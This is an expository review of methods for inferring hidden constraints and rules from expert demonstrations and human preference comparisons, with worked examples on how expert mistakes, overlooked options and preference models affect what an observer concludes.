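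In *Jointly Learning Cost and Constraints from Demonstrations for Safe Trajectory Generation*, Chaubey, Verdoja and Kyrki (2024) assume that a hidden constraint affects only part of each demonstration. For example, a person moving a hand around an obstacle follows their ordinary preferences except near the obstacle. The method divides the path into overlapping stretches of three points and estimates for each stretch how the person weighs position against effort. Where the estimate is an outlier, they assume that a hidden constraint was active. The method then estimates these weights again from the remaining stretches and uses them to work out the shape of the constraint.

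They tested this in simulation and on a real robot, and also found that a wrong cost affects the constraints the method learns. The method assumes that the person's preferences stay the same along the path. If the commuter left the direct road only at the bay with the best view, that stretch would be an outlier too, and the method could mistake the view for an obstacle.

Liu and colleagues' survey describes a method by Jang and colleagues that starts with a list of features that belong to the task. The method learns a total reward, attributes as much of it as possible to those features, and treats the remainder as the rule. The list for commuting would probably include time and fuel but not sea views, so a commuter's liking for the sea would be treated as part of the rule. The survey also covers work by Liu and Zhu, who assume that the reward and the constraint are both weighted sums of known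 features. This assumption lets their method converge on a single constraint, but the accuracy of that constraint depends on how well the assumed form fits.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* instead compares experts who have different preferences. One driver may want the shortest route and another the most scenic, but neither can use a closed road. The trips aren't labeled by type of expert, so the method estimates which type made each trip, adjusts each type's preferences, adds bans that make all the trips together more probable, and repeats these steps.

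One test used a 6-by-6 grid, with ten trips by a traveller who liked grass and ten by one who liked rocks. Neither could enter water. The method correctly banned the water, but it also banned some dry cells that neither traveller had visited. According to the paper, if the threshold for adding a ban is too low, the method will ban places that the experts merely disliked.

It is unclear how much comparing tastes helped. Over 50 runs, the method found an average of 95.5% of the forbidden cells, and a version that treated everyone as the same type found 93.5%. This difference is much smaller than the variation between runs. Comparing experts also cannot reveal a taste they all share, so if every commuter in the sample likes the sea, the motorway will still look closed.

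### Trusting only what experts have done

In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner and colleagues infer nothing from the options that experts pass up, so they do not mistake an expert's other goals or an unnoticed option for a rule. They assume only that all the experts obeyed the same limits on average harm.

Suppose one driver never uses Market Street and another uses it on one trip in ten. A learner that tosses a coin each morning to decide which driver to copy will use it on one trip in twenty. The learner's average harm is halfway between the two drivers' averages, so if both drivers kept within the limit, the learner does too. The same argument works for any number of experts mixed in any proportions, even if they choose badly or have unusual tastes, as long as they obey the rules.

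The method calculates each expert's average for certain features, such as speed, and permits any policy whose averages match a mixture of the experts' averages. Lindner and colleagues prove that this is the largest set of policies that anyone could guarantee to be safe based on demonstrations like these. For any policy outside the set, some combination of rewards and rules would forbid it even though every expert behaved perfectly. In the example, using Market Street on 11% of trips might be fine, but the limit could be exactly 10%.

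The example also shows why a learned reward cannot guarantee safety. If the limit is one trip in ten, the best policy within that limit mixes the two roads. A reward without a separate limit makes that mixture optimal only if both roads are equally good, but then using Market Street every day is optimal too. In tests on 10-by-10 grids with limits on visits to certain cells, the mixture method consistently produced safe policies. Three methods based on inverse reinforcement learning did not, even though one of them was given the experts' true rewards.

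If no expert has used the canal road, a learner that describes trips by the roads taken will never deliver to the boatyard. Kim and colleagues object to this weakness on new tasks.

How serious this is depends on the features. In a driving simulator, Lindner and colleagues learned limits from cars turning left and right at a junction, then applied them to a car going straight on. The turns were relevant because limits on speed and on distance from other cars apply in any direction. The car stayed safe, and in the driving tests the method earned high rewards once it had about 200 demonstrations. When the search could not find a permitted policy, the car stood still before the junction by default, which was safe but earned no reward.

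The method's safety guarantee does not depend on the experts choosing well. With enough demonstrations, the method also matches the reward of the best lawful policy, but the proof of this assumes that the experts are optimal or nearly so and that new tasks come from the same population as the experts' tasks.

### Options that exist only for the observer

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) shows what happens when a robot is wrong about someone's choice set. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging, without noticing a plain, cheap packet that contains more. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packets infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. A constraint learner, which takes as given that the shopper wants cheap peanuts, would instead infer that a rule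 forbids the plain packet.

Freedman and colleagues distinguish five kinds of error by which options the robot wrongly adds or leaves out and by whether the person could take the best option in either set. They tested each kind in 24 simulated cases on grids with lava and a goal. Regret is the reward the robot loses compared with a robot that knows the true choice set, so negative regret means the mistake helped.

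| Class | The robot's error | Could the person take the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves out real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Adds unavailable options | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Adds unavailable options | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Does both | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so most errors did no harm. The high mean for B3 comes from a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7. In one example, a person has only two poor routes and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list of the person's options leaves out the other poor route and includes several shorter ones with less lava that the person didn't have. The person's choice is the worst on that list, so the robot concludes that the person prefers long routes through lava.

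The results for A1 and A2 are exact opposites because swapping the person's choice set with the robot's turns one error into the other, and the person picks the same option in both cases. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero whenever either set is equally likely to be the person's, with the other being the robot's, and the person would choose the same option from both. Real errors may not balance out this way. In a further test, the simulated person assumed that every demonstration had to end at the goal, and so never considered a route that avoided the lava altogether. The robot inferred that the person had rejected that route, and its regret was 0.666.

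Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming a large choice set, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. This advice is risky for constraint learning. If no rule is in force and the expert took the best option in either set, as in the A classes, the observer has no reason to infer a ban. In the B classes, the best option in the assumed set was not available to the expert, and an observer who knows the reward will wrongly conclude that it is forbidden. Adding options to the assumed set can create this mistake, while leaving options out of the proof by contradiction can only hide a real rule.

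An observer can allow for the possibility that the expert did not know about an option. Let q be the probability that the van's driver knows about Market Street. A driver who does not know about it will never use it, whether or not it is closed, so the likelihood ratio in favour of a closure can never exceed

1 / (1 − q).

If q is 95%, the limit is 20. An observer who initially gives the closure a 1% chance can therefore never raise it above 17%, however many trips the driver makes. Without this allowance, five trips raised it to 86%. A larger forgone gain does not help either, because a driver who has never heard of Market Street will ignore it whether it saves one minute or thirty. Telling the driver about the street is much more useful. If the driver then switches to it, there was no rule, and if the driver stays on the ring road, ignorance is no longer an explanation.

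Economists have models of limited attention, in which people choose the best of the options they notice. An observer can sometimes use these models to work out what someone noticed without asking. Suppose a shopper looks only at the first page of search results and buys a kettle. The shop then withdraws a different kettle, a third kettle moves up onto the first page, and the shopper buys that one instead. The withdrawn kettle must have been on the first page, because otherwise removing it would not have changed what the shopper saw. The shopper therefore saw it and chose something else. Constraint learning needs forgone options of this kind, although the observer still has to know what the shopper wanted.

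### Obstacles the expert finds on the way

Experts may also discover their options while carrying out the task. Suppose a driver new to town sets off down Market Street, finds a barrier after 3 minutes, drives back to the depot and takes the 11-minute ring road, for a total of 17 minutes. The canal road would have taken only 14, so an observer who assumes the driver knew about the barrier from the start will conclude that the canal road is closed too.

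Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring Obstacles and Path Validity from Visibility-Constrained Demonstrations*, study a demonstrator on a flat map that can see in every direction but not through obstacles. It plans the shortest route around the obstacles it has seen so far and replans when it sees more. The complete path may therefore be far from the shortest, so the earlier methods of comparing it with better alternatives cannot be used.

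The observer must instead judge each decision by what the demonstrator had seen at the time. The method treats a proposed layout of obstacles as consistent with the demonstration if, at each relevant turning point, the next leg lies on a shortest route to the goal around the obstacles seen by then. To assess a new path, the method searches for a consistent layout that leaves the path clear. If it finds one, the path is possibly safe, and if it can prove that none exists, the path is certainly unsafe.

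Knuth and colleagues tried this in a simulated house, with 100 candidate paths in each of 50 runs. On average, the method classified 64 paths as certainly unsafe and 14 as possibly safe, and could not decide about the other 22. Fewer than 5 of the 14 possibly safe paths were clear, though a robot that can turn back could still try those 14 one after another. The "certainly unsafe" label depends on the assumption that every obstacle touches a point where the demonstrator turned, so a table alone in the middle of a room could make it wrong. The observer must also know both the demonstrator's path and where the demonstrator stopped to take in new information.

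### Manners, audiences and teaching

The economist Amartya Sen describes a guest who likes cake but thinks it rude to take the largest slice. The guest takes the 80-gram slice when offered slices of 80 and 100 grams, but takes the 100-gram slice when there is also one of 120 grams. An observer who knows that the guest wants as much cake as possible infers from the first choice that 100-gram slices are forbidden. The second choice contradicts this, so no fixed list of forbidden slices fits both choices.

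The guest is following a rule, but which slice it forbids depends on what else is on the tray. An observer who had seen only the second tray would conclude that 120-gram slices are forbidden, and would be surprised when the guest took one from a tray that also held a 150-gram slice. Constraint learning can represent the rule if the observer treats the whole tray as part of the state and bans taking the largest slice, but the observer has to suspect that the other slices matter.

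Experts may also act differently when others are watching. The same guest might take the largest slice when alone, in which case the rule is mainly about how to behave around other people. A driver who knows that a camera is recording may drive slower than the law requires, and an observer who learns from the recording will infer a speed limit that is too low.

A demonstration may also be meant to teach. Freedman and colleagues mention earlier research on robots that misjudge how much a person is trying to teach. Suppose an instructor takes a trainee past the depot's second gate because the trainee will need it next week. An observer who thinks the instructor is only making a delivery would look for a closed road to explain the detour. An instructor might also swing unnecessarily wide around a pothole to make sure the trainee notices it, which would make the forbidden area look larger than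 it is.

A teacher who knows how the learner reasons can make the inference easier, for example by choosing a delivery on which a closed road would save half an hour. But the learner may then mistake ordinary work for teaching. A trainee who expects the instructor to demonstrate every closure may assume that any road the instructor never detoured around is open, when that day's deliveries just didn't go near it.

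## When the expert makes mistakes

An expert can have the goal the observer assumes, know every available option, obey every rule, and still choose badly. The proof by contradiction doesn't account for such mistakes, because it treats every better option the expert passed up as forbidden.

Suppose the van's driver makes a delivery in 12 minutes. Three other routes break no known rule and take 9, 10.5 and 11.5 minutes. If the driver always picks the best lawful route, all three must be forbidden. But if the observer knows only that the driver's time is at most 20% above the best lawful time, then the best lawful time is at least 12/1.2 = 10 minutes, and only the 9-minute route must be forbidden. The other two may be lawful routes that the driver missed, which the observer would wrongly rule out by assuming that the driver always picks the best one.

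### What a margin for error leaves

Suppose a demonstration has cost c, which may exceed the lowest permitted cost by up to a fraction δ, the slack. The observer can then prove that an option is forbidden only if its cost is below c/(1 + δ). Chou and colleagues suggest keeping only these options when demonstrations are imperfect, but warn that the observer may learn little from them if δ is large. Even a small δ can be too much. The ring road takes 11 minutes and Market Street takes 10, so if the driver's slack might be 10% or more, taking the ring road every day no longer proves that Market Street is closed.

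The meaning of δ also depends on what the observer counts as cost. If the observer adds 30 minutes of loading to every delivery, the driver's behavior is the same, but the 12-minute drive becomes a 42-minute job. A slack of 20% then covers any alternative that takes at least 35 minutes in total, so the observer can rule out only routes that take less than 5 minutes to drive.

Long trips cause a similar problem. If a trip takes 60 minutes, only alternatives under 50 minutes are certainly forbidden, because the driver could have lost all 10 minutes at a single junction. Changing one small part of a demonstration is otherwise a good way to locate forbidden cells, but it works less well here because a small change rarely saves a sixth of the trip.

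Repeated trips can show that δ is too low. If the driver makes the same delivery in 12 minutes on Monday and 9.5 on Tuesday, both lawfully, Monday's trip took at least 26% longer than the best lawful time, so a slack of 20% is too low. But repeated trips cannot show that δ is high enough, since a driver who takes 12 minutes every day might be wasting any amount of time, so in practice the user has to choose δ. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* sets it according to how much the user trusts the demonstrations.

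### Grading the doubtful options

Instead of discarding the options between 10 and 12 minutes, the observer can give each one a probability of being forbidden. Chou and colleagues tried this with people who steered a simulated car around a box and between some trees. If a person's path cost c, the method treated any path cheaper than 0.9c as certainly forbidden. For a path with a cost c′ between 0.9c and c, the probability fell in a straight line:

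p = 1 − (c′ − 0.9c) / (0.1c).

For the 12-minute delivery, this formula treats every route under 10.8 minutes as certainly forbidden and gives the 11.5-minute route a 42% probability of being forbidden. It assumes that people take at most about 11% longer than the fastest lawful route. With a slack of 20%, the probability would fall in a straight line from 100% at 10 minutes to zero at 12, so the 10.5-minute route would get 75% and the 11.5-minute route 25%.

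The program that fills in the map then gives each cell a probability instead of a 0 or a 1, and the probabilities along a suspect path must add up to at least p. This treats repeated evidence differently from the likelihood method. If ten suspect paths cross the same unvisited cell and each has p = 0.5, setting that cell to 0.5 satisfies all ten conditions, so the other nine paths add nothing to the first.

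The graded version also loses the guarantee that every cell marked as forbidden is in fact forbidden. Its error in the driving test was the highest of any experiment in the paper. Chou and colleagues expected this, because the method may mislabel some paths. They also assumed the straight line rather than deriving it from how often these drivers missed a better path.

### Using only the clearest cases

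Peng and Billard train a policy to earn reward and keep only the trajectories whose reward exceeds the demonstration's by more than the slack. Within those trajectories, they treat a step as reliably forbidden only if it is more than a set distance from everything the expert did. They then train a neural network on these steps and the demonstrations to learn the rule.

In one test, a simulated robot arm could move at up to 0.58 m/s in each direction, but its user wanted at most 0.48 m/s in one direction and 0.19 m/s in another. After learning from 30 demonstrations, the arm broke these limits on 3.47% of steps. With the neural method from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, it broke them on 28.1%.

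Another test used ten demonstrations from a deliberately imperfect expert, with a slack of 3%. The arm had to reach a target without entering the space around some tall cylinders. The learned rule covered 94.2% of the forbidden space, but only 47.6% of the space it banned was forbidden under the true rule. The arm broke the true rule on just 0.47% of steps, so the result was safe but more restrictive than necessary.

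The printed formula for the slack filter is flawed. It multiplies the new trajectory's reward by 1 − δ, which makes the filter stricter only when rewards are positive. In the cylinder test, the reward was minus the path length, so the formula would let through paths about 3% longer than the demonstration.

The distance test helps decide which step of a suspect trajectory to blame, but it doesn't help when the expert missed an option. If a driver never noticed Market Street, there would be no recordings of them near it, so the method would treat its conclusion that the street is forbidden as one of its most reliable.

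*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* deals with a shortage of demonstrations. Its network compares each new trajectory with every recorded one and counts the evidence for and against its being allowed. These counts give a range of plausible values for the probability that the trajectory is allowed, and the method takes a value near the bottom of this range as the trajectory's score. The more confidence the user demands, the lower the score. A trajectory with two counts in its favour and none against scores 0.67 at 70% confidence and 0.46 at 90%. With eight counts in its favour, the scores rise to 0.87 and 0.77.

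At 70% confidence, the learned policies broke the true rule on fewer than 30% of runs for four of five simulated robots. The exception was a pendulum task, on which every method did badly. At 80% confidence, a walking robot broke the rule on fewer than 20% of runs with 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations, and it earned more reward with more demonstrations.

The method assumes that the expert's choices are optimal, and Subramanian and colleagues leave fallible experts to future work. If the expert has missed some permitted routes, the learned rule is too strict, and requiring more confidence makes it even stricter.

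### Mistakes that repeat

The exponential model of choice allows for mistakes through β. Liu and colleagues say the field uses it partly because it fits imperfect behaviour better. When a driver takes the slower of two roads, the likelihood ratio in favour of a ban on the faster one is one divided by the driver's error rate. If the driver takes the slower road on 5% of days when both are open, one such choice gives a ratio of 20. An error rate of 1% gives a ratio of 100. If the roads' travel times differ by a minute, these rates correspond to β of about 2.9 and 4.6.

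The observer can therefore fit β by watching the driver choose between roads that are known to be open, which works better than fitting it on the trips used to infer the rule. The most careless driver the model allows has β = 0 and picks either road with equal probability. Such a driver would take the slower road ten days in a row only once in 1,024 times, so a ban explains the record better whatever the value of β. But a driver who misread the map once, and has followed the same route ever since, would also take the slower road every day. The model doesn't account for such a driver, so an observer using it would mistake the habit for a rule.

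Suppose there is a chance s that the expert always makes the same mistake about an option. Otherwise the expert passes it up by accident with probability e on each trip. After N trips without the option, the likelihood ratio in favour of a ban is

1 / (s + (1 − s)eᴺ).

As the trips accumulate, eᴺ shrinks towards zero and the ratio approaches 1/s. With s at 5%, the limit is 20, the same as for a driver who might never have heard of Market Street. This limit also applies to any other mistake that the expert repeats.

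The table shows how this changes the observer's belief that Market Street is closed, starting from a 1% chance. It uses the three-route example with β = 1, in which a driver who is free to use Market Street takes another route by mistake on 28% of trips.

| Trips on the ring road | Accidental lapses only | With a 5% chance of a repeated mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 11.5% | 7.5% |
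| 5 | 86% | 16% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 17% |

Even with unlimited trips, the observer could go from 1% to 95% confidence in the rule only by putting the chance of a repeated mistake below about 1 in 1,900.

Watching other drivers is more useful than watching the same one for longer. If each has an independent 5% chance of making the mistake, two drivers who both avoid Market Street can raise the ratio to 400 and the belief to 80%. Three drivers can raise them to 8,000 and 99%. But if all three learned their routes from the same faulty map, their mistakes aren't independent, and the ratio still can't exceed 20.

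### How often experts miss a better option

To measure mistakes, a researcher needs a task in which the goal and all the rules are known. Chess endgames come close. For positions with six pieces or fewer, computers have worked out the result of perfect play, so the researcher can check which moves were good.

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, counted a move as a blunder if it turned a won position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn position into a loss. They examined 24.6 million positions from online amateur games, many played with three minutes per player for the whole game, and 880,000 from tournament games between the world's strongest players.

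A simple formula roughly matched how often players blundered. If a position has n legal moves, b of which are blunders, the blunder rate is

b / (c(n − b) + b),

where c is how many times more likely the player is to choose any given sound move than any given blunder. The best fit was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the top players. For a position with 20 legal moves, the formula gives these rates.

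| Blunders among the 20 moves | Amateurs | Top players |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 6% | 1% |
| 19 | 56% | 16% |

Suppose a spectator suspects that an unstated rule forbids the only sound move in the last of these positions, and then sees the player choose another move. The likelihood ratio in favour of the rule is 1.8 if the player is an amateur and about 6 if the player is one of the best in the world. If there were ten sound moves and a top player avoided them all, the ratio would be about 100.

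The strength of the evidence therefore depends heavily on how hard the better option was to find. In the data, raising the share of legal moves that were blunders by 20 percentage points affected the error rate more than a difference of 600 rating points, the gap between a fairly weak amateur and a good one. Players rated 2700, among the best in the world, blundered more often when 90% of the legal moves were blunders than players rated 1200 did when 30% were.

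Choosing better experts does not always help either. In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. In the examples, the players had a forced win and could not do worse than a draw, so Anderson and colleagues doubt that they gave up the win on purpose. A constraint learner that gave the most weight to the strongest players would be misled most in these positions.

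Players also blundered more often on moves they had thought about for longer, even in the same position, presumably because they took longer when they did not know what to do. An observer who also knows how long each choice took could give less weight to options that an expert passed up after hesitating.

Outside solved positions, the observer, rather than the expert, may be wrong about which option was better. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) compares players move by move with a chess program of similar strength. Players who departed from the program's choice did not necessarily do worse, and some departures led to better results. A constraint learner that used the program as its standard would count such moves as sacrifices that need a rule to explain them.

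Unlike chess players, who often face new positions, commuters make the same choice every morning. In February 2014, a two-day strike closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of the time. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) used travel-card records to see what commuters did after the stations reopened.

Of the commuters, 6,946 had travelled between the same two stations on all ten working days before the strike. A week after the stations reopened, those who had travelled differently during the strike were 5.4 percentage points more likely to have changed their journey than those who had not. Other ways of identifying the affected commuters gave differences of 1.2 to 2.8 points. Larcom and colleagues think the true figure is closer to 5.4, because the other definitions put many affected people in the comparison group. But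 people who travelled differently during the strike may be more willing to change their journeys in general, which would make 5.4 too high.

Each of these people had a record of ten identical trips, enough for the likelihood method to give a ratio of about 500,000 when the option they passed up saves just one minute. Yet no rule had kept them from the journeys they later preferred. If about one in twenty was repeating a mistake, it would be more sensible to cap the ratio at 20. This comparison is rough because it concerns commuters who had any better journey available, not the chance of overlooking one particular road. It also leaves out anyone who had a better journey but did not find it in two crowded days.

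The commuters' mistakes may not have been independent. The Underground map distorts distances, and the strike had more effect on people who lived where the distortion was greater. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2017) conclude in the published version that the effort of searching for a route is unlikely alone to explain the poor choices. If a shared map causes the mistake, thousands of commuters can miss the same good route, and an observer who treats their choices as independent evidence will be almost certain of a rule that does not exist.

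A disruption can have the same effect as telling a driver about Market Street. If the ring road closes for a day, a driver who has overlooked the street may discover it and keep using it afterwards.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the matter

Anderson and colleagues could count mistakes because they knew the rules. An observer who knows neither the rules nor the mistakes faces a problem that more data cannot solve. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves this for the related task of inferring what a person wants.

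We can model a person as a reward together with a planner, which is everything that turns the reward into behaviour, including the person's biases and blind spots. An observer sees only the behaviour. For any reward, some planner would produce exactly that behaviour, because a planner can behave the same way whatever the reward is. This is true even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation. A robot that acts on its best guess about the reward therefore cannot rule out doing at least half as badly as the worst possible case.

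Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. They show that some of the simplest explanations are absurd. In one, the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way. In another, the person wants to perform each action for its own sake. In a third, the person hates every action they take and always picks the worst one available. Each needs a program hardly longer than one that describes the behaviour alone.

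A believable explanation has to specify how strong each of the person's biases is, so it is probably longer than one that doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this informally and call it a conjecture. They also show that reversing both the reward and the planner gives an explanation of about the same length. We therefore cannot use simplicity to distinguish a person who pursues a goal competently from one who wants the opposite and fails every time.

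In constraint learning the observer already knows the reward, which rules out these absurd explanations. But the one-line proof also works with a rule in place of the reward. A driver who plans perfectly and is forbidden to use Market Street makes the same trips as a driver who is allowed to use it but never considers it. The two descriptions are about equally simple, and giving the driver new deliveries does not distinguish them if the driver overlooks the street every time.

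The observer might treat mistakes as a sensible use of limited time and attention, which would make them predictable. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this extremely difficult in practice, and add that it assumes people want roughly what evolution selected for. The observer could also ask people which of their choices were mistakes. But people's answers change with the order of the questions and the framing of the issue, so the observer would still have to decide which answers to believe.

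Armstrong and Mindermann do not think the problem is hopeless. People constantly judge one another's wishes and mistakes and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that do not come from observation. The paper calls these normative assumptions and proposes looking for the smallest set that would let a machine infer the rest. One promising method it mentions starts with a planner that makes only random errors and adjusts it to fit an agent that makes systematic ones.

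The slack δ, the parameter β and the 5% chance of a repeated mistake are all assumptions about the planner. An observer cannot infer them from the same trips they are meant to interpret, but can measure them on tasks with known rules, as with the chess players. This also requires assuming that the expert makes similar mistakes on both kinds of task.

A learner can also stay safe without assuming that the expert chooses well, as in the safe-mixture method of Lindner and colleagues and the 2023 guarantee of Kim, Swamy and colleagues.

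### Several experts with different blind spots

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that different people miss different things to infer a reward from several imperfect demonstrators. For each demonstrator, the user declares a limit, much like δ, on how far the demonstrator's behaviour may fall short of the best. The method discards every candidate reward under which any demonstrator would exceed their limit. Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set of candidates, and the true reward stays in it as long as the declared limits are correct.

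The researchers tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that worked as short cuts. Each demonstrator knew about only one portal and did not use the other 19. The researchers scored each method by how far the truly best behaviour fell short of optimal under the reward it had learned, with zero being a perfect score. With one demonstrator, the new method scored 0.389 and a method based on the exponential model scored 0.564. With all 20 demonstrators, the new method improved to 0.043, while the exponential method improved only to 0.550.

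The exponential method fits one reward to the combined record, in which nearly everyone walks past any given portal. Adding demonstrators does not change this, because each new one knows only one portal and ignores the rest. The exponential method did better in a second test, where each new demonstrator knew all of the previous one's portals plus one more. Its score fell from 0.594 to 0.330, but the new method's fell from 0.428 to 0.002.

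The researchers also tried a small language model on arithmetic problems that required up to five different tools. Each of five demonstrators used one tool correctly and wrote a wrong instruction for every other tool. After training, the model rated a fully correct answer above a nearly correct one 70.2% of the time on average with the new method and 32.3% with the exponential one. The exponential method treats repeated mistakes as random, and it did worse than the 50% a model would score by giving every answer the same rating.

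Variety should help a constraint learner even more directly, because a single law-abiding driver who uses Market Street shows that it isn't banned, no matter how many others have taken different routes.

The weak point is the declared limits, which Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues admit users may not know. They suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while checking the results. A limit that is too generous leaves many wrong rewards among the candidates, while one that is too tight can eliminate the true reward. The basic method would give no warning of the second error, because a reward that is the same everywhere satisfies any limit, so the set of candidates never becomes empty.

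## Human feedback and the rules behind a lower-scoring choice

People also reveal unstated rules when they compare finished pieces of work. Companies that build chatbots show a person two answers to the same question and ask which is better. The two answers and the person's choice make up a *preference pair*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses many such pairs to train a model to give answers that people prefer.

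Suppose a human annotator compares two answers that have scores on a known measure of quality, and prefers the one with the lower score. Something the measure leaves out must explain the choice. It may be a rule, such as never insulting the reader, but it may also be a preference for long answers or an accidental selection.

### What one preference shows

Most work on preference pairs uses a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a utility u, and the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two:

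P(A preferred to B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−β(u(A) − u(B)))]

This is the exponential formula that Scobee and Sastry use for trajectories, with only two options in the sum. To allow for an unstated rule, we can write the utility as

u(A) = R(A) − w × v(A),

where R is the known quality, v is how badly the answer breaks the rule, and w is the weight people give to the rule.

Suppose an annotator prefers an answer of quality 5 to one of quality 8. If β = 1 and there is no rule, the probability of this preference is 1/(1 + e³), or about 0.05. If the better answer breaks a rule whose weight far exceeds 3 points, the preference is practically certain. The likelihood ratio in favour of such a rule is therefore about 21.

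Annotators also misread answers and click the wrong button. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, the probability of this preference without a rule rises to 0.9 × 0.047 + 0.1 × 0.953, or about 0.14. With the rule it falls to 0.9, so the ratio drops to 6.5. A larger gap in quality would raise the ratio only a little, and never above 9, because flipped labels would still favour the worse answer 10% of the time, however bad it was.

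Adding annotators helps much more. If three people label the same pair of answers, err independently and all prefer the lower-scoring one, the likelihood ratio is about 280, which would raise an observer's belief in the rule from 1% to 74%. If one of the three disagrees, the ratio is only about 5.

Researchers can also use preference pairs to measure the weight of a rule. If the weight w is 6, people should split evenly between a harmless answer and a rule-breaking one that is 6 points better. A researcher can look for this even split by offering better and better rule-breaking answers, whereas someone watching the van has to wait for roadworks to change the gap between the routes.

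Another advantage is that the annotator certainly had the rejected answer on the screen, while the van's driver may never have heard of Market Street. But the annotator may still have judged that answer badly. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024), which tries to recover annotators' principles, mentions earlier findings that annotators sometimes favour assertive or grammatical answers over true ones. If the better answer scored 8 because it was accurate, an annotator who could not check the facts may not have noticed that it was better.

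The main disadvantage is that the observer rarely knows the true quality of an answer. Advice about a divorce has no objective measure like the number of minutes a trip takes. Developers often estimate quality with a reward model, a network trained to predict people's preferences. If annotators obeyed the unstated rule, the reward model has probably learned it already. It may then give the rule-breaking answer the lower score, so the observer sees no sacrifice from which to infer the rule.

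### Sorting runs into groups

In a simulation, researchers can avoid this difficulty because they set the reward themselves. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) adds unknown penalties to a known reward. Each feature of the environment, such as being inside a certain region, has a binary variable for whether it is a constraint and a number for the size of the penalty.

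This method, like the 2022 method of Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, samples many candidate rules according to how well they explain the evidence. Its evidence is people's preferences, and it can check each candidate rule against them without training a new policy.

Comparing every pair of runs would take a person far too long, so in this method they roughly sort the runs into groups, such as good, bad and very bad. Sorting 180 runs into three groups of 60 gives 10,800 pairs of runs from different groups. These pairs are not independent evidence, because putting one run in the wrong group affects 120 of them.

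In one test, a moving point had to reach a goal without entering two regions, which had penalties of 10 and 100. The method correctly identified both as constraints. An ordinary preference-learning method, which has no switches, also penalized two features that had no penalty. But the sorting did not show how much worse the second region was. The Bradley–Terry model treats all preferences alike, whether one run is slightly or vastly better than another.

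Papadimitriou and Brown therefore let the person say how large the gaps between groups are. In this test, the gap between bad and very bad was about four times the gap between good and bad. When the formula compares two runs, it subtracts a margin from the better run's score, so that run has to win by more. The method adjusts these margins until the inferred scores have the right proportions. This brought the penalties much closer to their true values. However, the researchers took the proportion from the true rewards, while a person would have to estimate it.

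Another experiment used a hidden line that a simulated half-cheetah and a simulated ant should not cross, 8 units from the origin for the half-cheetah and 10 for the ant. From 100 good and 100 bad runs, the new method located the line with mean squared errors of 0.07 and 0.20. The method from *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* had errors of 70 and 103 because it tended to put the line near the starting position. It also took about six hours, while the new method took less than one. The comparison is uneven, since only the new method received runs marked as bad.

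### Asking about harm separately

Developers of language models can make up for the missing measure of quality by asking annotators two questions. In Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023), annotators judge separately which answer is more helpful and which is less harmful. One network learns a reward from the helpfulness labels, and another learns a harm score from the harmfulness labels. The language model then learns to be as helpful as possible while keeping the average harm score below a limit.

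When annotators label harm separately, they report directly which answer is worse, so nobody has to infer a rule from their choice of a lower-scoring answer. But someone has to know in advance what to ask about. If the annotators also follow a rule about naming private individuals, for example, and don't think of it as a question of harm, the harm labels will miss it.

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* that comparisons of harm show which of two runs is worse but not by how much, and a limit on average harm depends on the amounts. Suppose a policy's five runs do 2, 6, 10, 14 and 98 units of harm, for an average of 26. A model that scores them 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 gets every comparison right, but its average is only 10. If the limit is 20, the model will approve the policy even though it breaks the limit.

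Real harms often have a lopsided distribution because one accident leads to others. For example, a robot that has hit an obstacle is more likely to get into trouble again soon. Li, Ruan and Geng found that the Bradley–Terry model tends to produce a symmetric distribution of costs, and so underestimates the average.

Their remedy adds a label that marks each run as safe or unsafe. The usual method treats this label as a comparison with an imaginary run exactly at the limit, which has an estimated cost of 0, so safe runs should score below 0 and unsafe ones above it. Li, Ruan and Geng require unsafe runs to score above a higher number, δ, which raises the estimated costs of those runs further. They call the range between 0 and δ a dead zone.

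They tested this in simulated navigation tasks, where a robot had to reach a goal, push a box or press a button while avoiding obstacles. The table shows the average harm the trained robots did.

| Task | Limit | Trained with the true costs | Plain Bradley–Terry | With the dead zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 20.7 | 27.0 | 18.5 |
| Push | 35 | 36.2 | 41.9 | 34.9 |
| Button | 40 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 37.5 |

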